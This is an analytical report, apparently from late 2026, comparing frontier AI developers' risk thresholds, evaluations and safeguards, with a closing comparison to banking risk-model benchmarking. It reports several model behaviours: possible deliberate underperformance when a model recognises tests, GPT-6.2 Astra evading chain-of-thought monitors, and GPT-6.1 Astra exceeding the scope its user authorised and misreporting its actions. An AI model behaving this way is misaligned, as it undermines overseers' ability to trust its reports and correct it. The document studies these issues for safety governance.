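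A model can also meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Google DeepMind's automation threshold covers a model that could, at roughly comparable cost, automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. An automated researcher that cost four times as much as a person could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

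A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Each company therefore measures models against its own staff. The same model might replace every researcher at a firm of fifty people but only half the roles at a firm of three thousand, where the work is more specialised, so both firms could report correctly and reach different tiers. To check a tier, outsiders would also need to know how the firm's staff work, and few do.

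Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and three of the last four changed the wording of a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it made one change because readers could take "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is very different because doubling the input need not double progress. Two assessors could therefore have interpreted the same wording differently. The revisions probably improve the wording, but anyone comparing tiers over time has to record which version each tier came from.

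### One finding in each framework

Suppose a developer finds that, compared with the tools available in 2021, its model gives people with basic training substantial help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody disputes this result.

This is close to the definition of High in OpenAI's framework. It meets the definition if the help "enables" novices to create the threat, rather than taking them only part of the way. In that case, OpenAI needs security controls at its High standard, and strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

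Under Anthropic's policy, the finding fits the first row of the table if the help extends to deployment and the threat could be catastrophic. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, and security for the model.

Google DeepMind's assessors would also have to place the help in their reference scenarios and decide whether it added enough expected harm. They might conclude that it did not if they thought very few people with such limited resources would ever try.

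All three developers would most likely reach their first threshold and strengthen their safeguards. For the most widely discussed danger, this agreement matters more than the labels, but it is fragile. Anthropic's threshold may not be reached if the model helps with production but not deployment, and Anthropic has no threshold for hacking.

Other developers' thresholds depend on different facts. Amazon's framework of February 2025 sets a single critical threshold in each domain. For weapons, the model must give material help beyond other public research and tools, enough for a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. A model could give substantial help without meeting that threshold, and the baseline moves as public tools improve. Microsoft's framework, published the same month, has four levels from low to critical, so Microsoft would have to choose between the middle levels, while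 Amazon would decide only whether the model meets the threshold.

Meta's February 2025 framework defined its levels by outcomes. A model was critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a specified threat scenario, and high if it would significantly help without enabling the whole scenario. The example could meet either definition, but Meta would stop development at the critical level and only hold back release at the high one. OpenAI credits Meta's approach with helping to shape its five criteria for the risks it tracks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

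xAI used test scores. In its framework of August 2025, the standard for biological and chemical misuse was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This is much easier to check than "meaningful assistance", but it measures whether the model refuses, and the example is about what the model can do. A weak model that answered everything would fail, while a highly capable one that usually refused would pass. The rate also gives limited reassurance about a persistent user. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 versions would get at least one answer 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent and xAI also used filters, so this isn't an estimate of its risk, only a reason not to read 5% as "95% safe".

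In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with two kinds of limit. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, and crossing a "red line" means the risk is unacceptable. A model's abilities alone could bring it close to a yellow line, but its final risk zone also depends on where it is deployed and what safeguards it has. The zone is therefore closer to a judgment about the risk that remains after safeguards than to OpenAI's High level, which describes a model's ability before any safeguards.

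### Shared parts, different settings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has surveyed AI companies' safety policies in its series *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025 it had found twelve companies with published policies. Their common elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting work, and a process for updating the policy. The survey is good evidence that the industry has converged on what a framework should contain, but two policies with all these elements can still set their thresholds at very different levels.

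The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also looked at quality in its AI Safety Index of December 2025, which judged companies' practices against emerging standards, including the EU's Code. The institute found that many companies partly matched the standards, but with uneven depth and specificity, and it thought that the practices fell short of the measurability the Code envisages. These grades come from one organisation with firm views about the industry. However, the wording of the thresholds supports its point about measurability, since most of the terms in the table above, apart from the figures for AI research, have no number attached.

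### What happens if a competitor is less careful

A developer's duties can also depend on what its competitors do. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow those recommendations but won't commit to doing so alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe.

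Commitments for particular situations have replaced the old promise. Most of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay if it has to.
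- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to keep up, but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor evidence that everyone is being careful. This may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic writes that it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the commitments don't cover. If it goes ahead and relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the risk report.

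OpenAI's clause does the opposite and allows it to lower its safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, it may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The requirement to stay more protective limits a race to the bottom but doesn't rule one out. If several developers had the same clause and each stayed just above the least careful one, all of them could end up with safeguards nearly as weak as that developer's. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some protocols may depend on whether others adopt them.

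These clauses make sense because withholding a dangerous ability from customers achieves less once it is freely available elsewhere, and a company that stops alone gives up its influence. But they make the required safeguards depend on competitors' behaviour as well as on the model. The same model with the same users could need strong safeguards in March and weaker ones in September because another company released a product in June. The duties attached to the model's tier would change without any change in the tier itself.

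The clauses also require companies to compare themselves with competitors, which separate frameworks make difficult. To use its clause, OpenAI has to decide whether another company's model has reached OpenAI's own threshold and whether the safeguards are comparable. Anthropic has to judge whether its competitors' safety arguments are strong. Both would rely largely on their competitors' published documents, which differ in their terms, baselines and omissions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

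### Whether developers should share a bar

The best argument for separate thresholds is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that a proposed US federal framework for frontier AI covers cyber and CBRN abilities, recursive self-improvement and loss of control, all of which lack agreed methods of evaluation. It adds that the proposal would leave a government body to develop those methods later with the companies being measured. If companies shared a threshold but not a test, they could appear consistent while still measuring in different ways.

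Separate frameworks also let developers learn from each other. OpenAI took ideas from Meta, and OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's. If a regulator had locked in the 2023 designs, the industry might still be using thresholds that Anthropic has since found too vague or aimed at the wrong threat.

Critics reply that a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework divided safety experts, with some welcoming its clearer risk categories and others objecting. The revision dropped a promise not to release any model above "medium risk". OpenAI said the "low" and "medium" labels had served no operational purpose. The change was smaller than it looked, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the new framework also requires safeguards before a High model is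 released. Even so, a customer who remembered the old limit would now see models labelled "High" on sale, and would need to read both frameworks to work out whether anything had become more dangerous.

The argument that different products need different thresholds seems weaker. A company that lets people download its model faces different problems from one that keeps the model on its own servers. OpenAI accounts for this by adapting its tests and safeguards to the access people will have. It doesn't need another definition of dangerous help, because a novice who can make a known biological threat is equally dangerous whichever company's model helped.

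Developers could therefore agree now on a baseline year and a definition of severe harm, while leaving the rest open to change. This would require little of them, and they could keep their own tests. They could also publish how their thresholds correspond to those of other companies, and say where they have no threshold. Cyberattack would be the obvious place to start.

Anthropic thinks outsiders should eventually decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether it is good enough. It concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Its chief executive has since gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would need a single definition of speed. Lawmakers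 would have to choose a doubling, a fivefold increase or another figure, and decide which year to count from and whether each company's own researchers are a suitable basis for comparison.

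## How developers decide a threshold is reached and choose safeguards

A frontier safety framework affects a model only after someone tests the model and decides whether it has reached a threshold. The developer runs most of the tests, chooses which results count and makes the decision. It usually explains the outcome in a system card (a report published with the model) or in a periodic risk report covering several models.

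### From test to tier

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company first runs automated tests. If a model reaches a preset score on one of them, it may have reached a threshold, and experts can then look more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological ability, and other assessments labelled informational. Some of the newer tests are hard to connect to any threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model reads about an unpublished experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 such results from seven academics and calls the test exploratory. In another, the model carries out a simulated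 laboratory workflow on three harmless organisms. This test is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which covers a model that does all the practical work unaided, but a simulation can leave out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for organisations that apply for access. A risk tier assigned to one therefore applies to both.

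Anthropic relies less on preset scores than OpenAI does. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he thinks most of its decisions are good. He wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next biology threshold. OpenAI's preset scores partly settle that question for its automated tests, but not for the closer review by experts.

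Anthropic also assigns some models to a risk tier by comparing them with other models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and so kept the protections it already used for Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to handle a steady stream of new models, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

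Test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Refusals could otherwise hide what a determined attacker could get from the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, covers several variants of one trained model, including one without any biological safeguards.

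Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, while one who lets it try ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Both could report honestly and disagree about whether the model "can" do the task.

A model may also do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and did slightly worse on the tests for High biological ability. He worries that models might be underperforming on purpose, though a small drop has many possible causes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and might have stronger hidden capabilities.

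A working exploit is better evidence of what a model can do than a failed attempt, which may show only that the testers ran out of time or ideas. This makes it easier to establish that a model has reached the highest cyber tiers than the highest biology tiers. Testers can have a model break into real software in an isolated setting, but they can't ethically ask it to help build a real biological weapon, so biology tests rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion.

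### When the evidence is unclear

Behind the same tier and the same safeguards there can be three quite different positions:

- The developer has found that the model reached the threshold.
- The developer could not rule out that the model reached it.
- The developer applied the safeguards as a precaution, whether or not it had decided that the model reached the threshold.

A developer can adopt a threshold's safeguards without finding that its model has reached the threshold. It often does so because it cannot rule that out, but it may also adopt them early because they are ready or because it expects the next model to need them.

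Anthropic combined the last two when it first used its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025. It activated them for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model had reached the threshold for biological and other unconventional weapons. It said it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later. OpenAI later recalled that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology in June 2025, when it set out how it would strengthen its safeguards and tests. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as High in biology and activate the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

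Google DeepMind formally accounts for uncertainty with an alert threshold in its tests, which gives early warning that a model may be getting close to a critical capability level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Outsiders learn more from an alert than from a plain "not reached", but an alert isn't equivalent to OpenAI's High, which is a tier with its own safeguards.

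The most complete public example of a threshold going from "not reached" to "reached" is OpenAI's cyber tier in 2026:

| Model or date | Finding on the Critical threshold | Reason or response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Not reached | Found flaws and pieces of exploits, but couldn't carry out whole attacks on hardened targets alone |
| August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release | Not ruled out | Added monitoring of the model's actions, including in training and testing |
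| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reached | Strengthened protections and released the model |

In August, OpenAI acted before it had finished deciding whether a threshold had been reached. Acting early seems right for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is a danger to its developer's systems during testing, before any customer has used it.

The wording in system cards often blurs these positions. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity. For GPT-6.2, it "determined" that two models met the High threshold in biology. "Determined" sounds firmer, but a table of published tiers would show the same biology tier in both cases. Anthropic wrote that it "treats" Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities (CB-1 is the lower of its two biological and chemical thresholds).

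Developers also need a standard of proof, and they can reasonably choose different ones. If the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model has reached a threshold, a developer that moves up unless the chance is below 10% will assign the higher tier, while one that moves up only above 50% will not. If failing to protect a dangerous model is nine times as bad as protecting a harmless one, the better cut-off is 10%, because the expected harms are equal at that point (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Most people would consider failing to guard against a biological weapon more than nine times as bad as adding an unnecessary filter, which suggests an even lower cut-off. However, unnecessary filters affect many more users, and the harm they do includes blocking medical research.

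Anthropic's standard seems to have shifted. In 2025 it placed Opus 4 in a higher tier because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. It later judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. An assessor who applied the 2025 standard to either model might well have placed it in the higher tier. Part of the explanation is that CB-2 requires more than help for well-resourced attackers, since the model would have to replace a scarce specialist.

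The August *Risk Report* handles uncertainty differently, by splitting a conclusion into claims. One concerns models that pursue harmful aims across many situations without anyone noticing. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely" based on four arguments, such as its experience with earlier models, though each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. For example, four arguments that each cut the odds to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their original level. But if all four would fail for the same reason, such as models behaving well whenever they recognise a test, the combined reduction could be close to that of a single argument.

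New evidence can also raise a risk rating without a change in what a model can do. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" for Opus 5 to "low" for the 5.1 models because incidents during cyber tests had made the company less certain.

### Where the latest models stand

The table gives the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI assigned to their newest top models in November 2026.

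| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Past the lower threshold, below the higher one | High, below Critical |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the policy | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Threshold not reached | High, below Critical |

Anthropic had expert teams work with Mythos 5.2 on demanding biology scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model.

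These are estimates by graders and participants, so they don't show how a team without the model would have done. The quality of the work is also evidence that the model hasn't reached the higher threshold. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered, which a world-class specialist would be expected to get right. Anthropic's decision therefore looks reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. It would be more convincing if Anthropic had named in advance a feasibility score that would have changed the decision.

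GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than before on the biology tests for the High threshold and made a little progress on those for Critical. SecureBio found no distinct step change. Mowshowitz thinks the model probably isn't Critical in biology, but he isn't sure.

The cyber evidence is much clearer. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models could mount novel attacks on a simulated, well-defended company network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

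AISI's result matches OpenAI's tiers. OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High because Sol couldn't carry out whole attacks alone. This match is unusually good evidence that a self-assigned boundary corresponds to a real difference in ability, at least between these models. AISI's result doesn't show how far above the boundary the Astra models are, because they passed everything they had the chance to finish.

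Anthropic's policy has no cyber tier to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its strongest model so far at cyber tasks, and Mythos 5.2 may well meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), based on discussions among the industry body's members, describes an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds. The lack of a tier in Anthropic's policy is awkward for this account of the industry's progress. Members can evidently agree on thresholds in these discussions without writing them into their own policies.

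OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI research and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol as below High. It had not previously released a model at that level to the public. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its own threshold, which is a doubling of research speed. Mowshowitz strongly objects to that decision. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

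The two numbers may measure different things. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research compares today's pace with what it would be without AI, while Anthropic's threshold compares today's pace with the earlier trend. If research would otherwise have slowed to 60% of its old pace, a speed-up of 1.9 would bring it to 114%, well short of the doubling the threshold requires. If research would have kept its old pace without AI, the same speed-up would almost reach the threshold. A speed-up of 3 would exceed the threshold in the second case but not in the first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast research would have gone without AI, which testing the model cannot settle.

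Google DeepMind publishes separate reports under its framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A comparable report for Gemini 4 is hard to find, so the table can't include its tiers. A cyber alert for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives some reason to expect a stronger successor to be at or near the critical level, but it doesn't establish Gemini 4's tier.

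### Similar ability, different tiers

The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the two models were roughly tied on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If general ability determined dangerous ability, and both developers set the same thresholds, their risk tiers should match.

The two models' tiers match in biology, where both models are past one threshold and below another. In cybersecurity, one model is in the top tier and the other has no tier. In AI research, the labels differ, but this may be entirely because OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold. If METR's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's model would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold too.

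An index like Epoch's can only roughly control for dangerous ability, because an average hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that scores 80 in coding, mathematics, biology and hacking has the same average as one that scores 95, 95, 70 and 60. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research, but it had no specific training for cyber tasks, and Mythos 5.1 did far better on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

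Safeguards further complicate the comparison. Anthropic explained at the launch of Fable 5 that when a user's request triggered a safeguard, a less capable model answered instead. Developers test for danger with safeguards off, but a benchmark run on a public version with such a safeguard could understate the underlying model's capabilities in the fields that matter for its tier.

Even a rough tie makes it unlikely that one model is harmless in a field where the other is extremely dangerous, so a large gap between their tiers needs explaining. Here, the wording of the frameworks explains most of the gap. Running AISI's network test on Mythos 5.2, with the same settings and number of attempts, would give a more direct comparison.

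### What the safeguards consist of

Most safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, filter and monitor what people do with the model, or limit who can use it. Theft of the weights is especially serious because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | ASL-3 security | For GPT-6 Astra, stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies |
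| Filtering | Classifiers, with a weaker model answering flagged requests to Fable 5 | Classifiers around the model, and training to refuse |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of internal use, with some automatic blocking | Monitoring of the model's actions and written reasoning |
| Access | Mythos only for verified organisations | Advanced cyber access to GPT-6 Astra only for testers before launch |

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI's measures for weights, and OpenAI's announcement before the launch describes its access limit. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which covers the April 2026 version. Recommended levels are easier to compare across companies than lists of measures, as long as the companies use the same scale.

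Fable and Mythos are the same model and so have the same risk tiers, but their safeguards differ. A member of the public gets strict biology and cyber filters, while a vetted laboratory gets looser ones. The difference is justified because the laboratory needs these capabilities more and Anthropic knows who it is.

A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing its tier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after a change Anthropic made in August 2026. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and Fable 5 still blocked work with possible harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

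Readers can't tell from the 85% figure how much protection was lost, if any. Suppose the old filter blocked 10,000 requests a week, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 1,500. The new filter would still catch all 100 dangerous requests if Anthropic removed only false alarms, but only 15 if it cut dangerous and harmless blocks in equal proportion. The first case is closer to what Anthropic intended, but readers would need the catch rate as well as the number of blocks to know which occurred.

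Similar protections can also follow from different findings. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold, and to Opus 5 because it treated the model as having passed one. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber filters although Anthropic's policy contains no cyber threshold, whereas OpenAI has cyber safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra because it classifies the model as Critical in that area. Customers will notice little difference when one of these filters blocks a request, but Anthropic could loosen its cyber filters without revising a tier.

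Comparing safeguards by name also has limits. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can trigger a review that interrupts risky activity. According to InfoQ, the GPT-6 Astra system card reported a substantial decline in how well this reasoning can be monitored. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. A list of safeguards would include monitoring for both models, but it may protect less in the newer one.

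SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why developers use several layers of safeguards. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so other layers had covered the weakness in one. Two developers could both list "classifiers and refusals" as safeguards even if one depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

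The choice of safeguards also depends on the benefits the developer expects from the ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that firms must weigh the benefit to defenders, since many cyber skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Even if two companies agree completely on what a model can do, one that expects defenders to find and fix flaws quickly has a reason to open access early, while one that expects slow repairs has a reason to wait.

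### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evaluations measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. Reuters also reported that the model did not meet the company's own standards for alignment (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

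These reasons concern how the model behaved, whereas the High and Critical tiers describe capabilities. A model can be unfit for release even if it stays in the same capability tier as its predecessor. Anyone who looked only at capability tiers would have missed OpenAI's most consequential safety decision that month.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also makes the standard relative. It stops a company from getting worse from one release to the next, but it doesn't show that the predecessor was good enough. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was itself fairly misaligned.

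Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. That resembles one of the two problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. The decline may have been smaller this time, or the omissions less serious, and OpenAI may well have been right both times. An outsider would need to know the size of both declines and the level below which OpenAI won't release a model to check this.

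In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for accepting the cost of withholding a product, but argues that a private company shouldn't have to make this decision. OpenAI knew its model better than any regulator would have, and it acted on results it could have explained away. But its standard applied only to OpenAI. Another developer with the same test results and a less reliable predecessor could have called its model an improvement and released it.

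## Tests on identical cases in banking and software security

Banking supervisors have run identical-case tests for more than a decade, and security researchers have run similar tests with software flaws. In both fields, people judge a risk themselves, and their judgment affects what their organisation has to do.

### How a bank's estimate becomes a capital requirement

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which comes mainly from shareholders. Capital absorbs losses, so regulators require a minimum amount of it, set as a share of the bank's risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans.

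Regulators publish standard risk weights, but a bank can get permission to use its own model instead. The bank then estimates how likely the borrower is to default, how much of the loan the bank would lose, and how much the borrower would owe at default. A formula set by regulators turns these estimates into a risk weight. The first two estimates correspond to likelihood and severity in a DPIA, applied to financial loss.

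Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, show how a lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank needs. For a typical corporate loan, lowering the estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from 90% to 75%, even though the borrower is no less likely to default. If the loan is €100 million and the minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs €6 million of capital instead of €7.2 million. The €1.2 million it saves would support another €20 million of similar lending.

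Supervisors examine these models before banks use them, so banks have less freedom than a provider classifying its own system under the AI Act. The disagreements below arose despite this.

### The Basel Committee's test portfolios

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, published two studies of consistency in 2013. For its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013), 15 international banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical trading portfolios. A second round used more complicated portfolios, and the Committee found that the banks' results typically varied more as the positions became more complex. It warned that hypothetical portfolios show only how far results could vary, because a bank may hold few of the assets in the test.

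The other study, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), covered lending. The Committee used supervisory data from more than 100 banks, and 32 of them also provided estimates for a common set of governments, banks and companies. Most of the variation in the banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned, and the rest came from the practices of banks and their supervisors.

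The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. These differences could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though most banks were closer together.

Agreement on the ranking would not be enough to make AI tiers consistent. If one bank puts three borrowers' chances of default at 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and another puts them at 1%, 2% and 4%, they rank the borrowers identically. With a threshold at 1.5%, they would still place the second borrower in different tiers.

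Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The Committee suggests that a shortage of data may be part of the reason, because the borrowers in the test rarely default.

### The latest European results

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, repeats the trading test every year. For its *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks from 13 countries valued the same 105 financial instruments and calculated the risk of portfolios made from them.

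The EBA measures spread by taking the upper and lower quartiles, which mark off the highest and lowest quarters of banks, and dividing their difference by their sum. The last column below converts this into a ratio, so 1.3 means the bank at the upper quartile reported 1.3 times as much risk as the one at the lower quartile. Half of the banks were outside the range between the two quartiles.

| What the banks calculated | Average spread | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile |
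|---|---|---|
| Value at risk: the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed value at risk: the same, for a period of market turmoil | 27% | 1.7 |
| Incremental risk charge: losses from defaults and downgrades | 43% | 2.5 |
| Approximate capital requirement | 21% | 1.5 |

The banks agreed much more closely on what the instruments were worth than on how risky they were. The average spread in their valuations was between 1% and 3% for shares, interest rates, currencies and credit, though it was 14% for commodities. Different views of the current price therefore can't explain most of the disagreement about risk.

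Some of the variation comes from choices that the rules allow. Each bank picks its own period of market turmoil, and stressed results were closer among banks that had picked the same one. Value-at-risk results were also closer among banks that used the same general method, but they still varied noticeably.

Part of the apparent disagreement in earlier years came from the test itself. In the 2024 exercise, the spread in currency valuations was 19%. It fell to 3% after the EBA clarified how banks should record one type of currency contract, so the 19% greatly overstated how differently banks see currency risk.

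The same banks also applied a standard formula to the portfolios, which in theory should have produced almost identical answers. The EBA reports an average spread of 8%, down from 16% in 2022. Many of the remaining differences came from an unclear instruction about currencies, and others from individual banks putting an instrument in the wrong category. For one commodity portfolio, the EBA saw correct calculations followed by a "suspicious" choice of category, and that choice substantially changed the capital requirement.

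This is the closest banking parallel to the AI Act or Canada's questionnaire. A shared formula brought the results much closer together, but a bank still had to decide which category an instrument belonged to, just as a provider has to decide whether its tool does a "preparatory task".

The EBA also gave banks simpler portfolios to check that they were combining the numbers correctly. The spread was zero for most of these portfolios, yet some banks' results were far from the rest. Because the spread is based on quartiles, it doesn't reflect disagreement by fewer than a quarter of banks at either end. Only about a quarter of the banks that should have submitted these results did so, and they may have been the better prepared ones.

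### How much real differences in assets explain

For ordinary lending, the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), which covers 99 institutions, compares what banks report about their own customers rather than testing them on identical cases. For companies, the range containing nearly all banks' average default estimates narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. The spread among the middle half of banks barely changed, so most of the narrowing came from outliers moving closer to the rest. The EBA thinks regulators' efforts to standardise banks' methods may be responsible.

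The EBA grouped banks by how often their borrowers had defaulted over ten years, to see whether riskier customers explained the higher estimates. Average estimates rose with actual defaults, but the estimates in different groups overlapped widely, and past defaults alone didn't seem to justify the spread. The EBA ran a similar check on expected losses after a default, which should be smaller if the bank holds more collateral. For corporate loans, the size of the loans relative to their collateral explained only 15% of the variation between banks.

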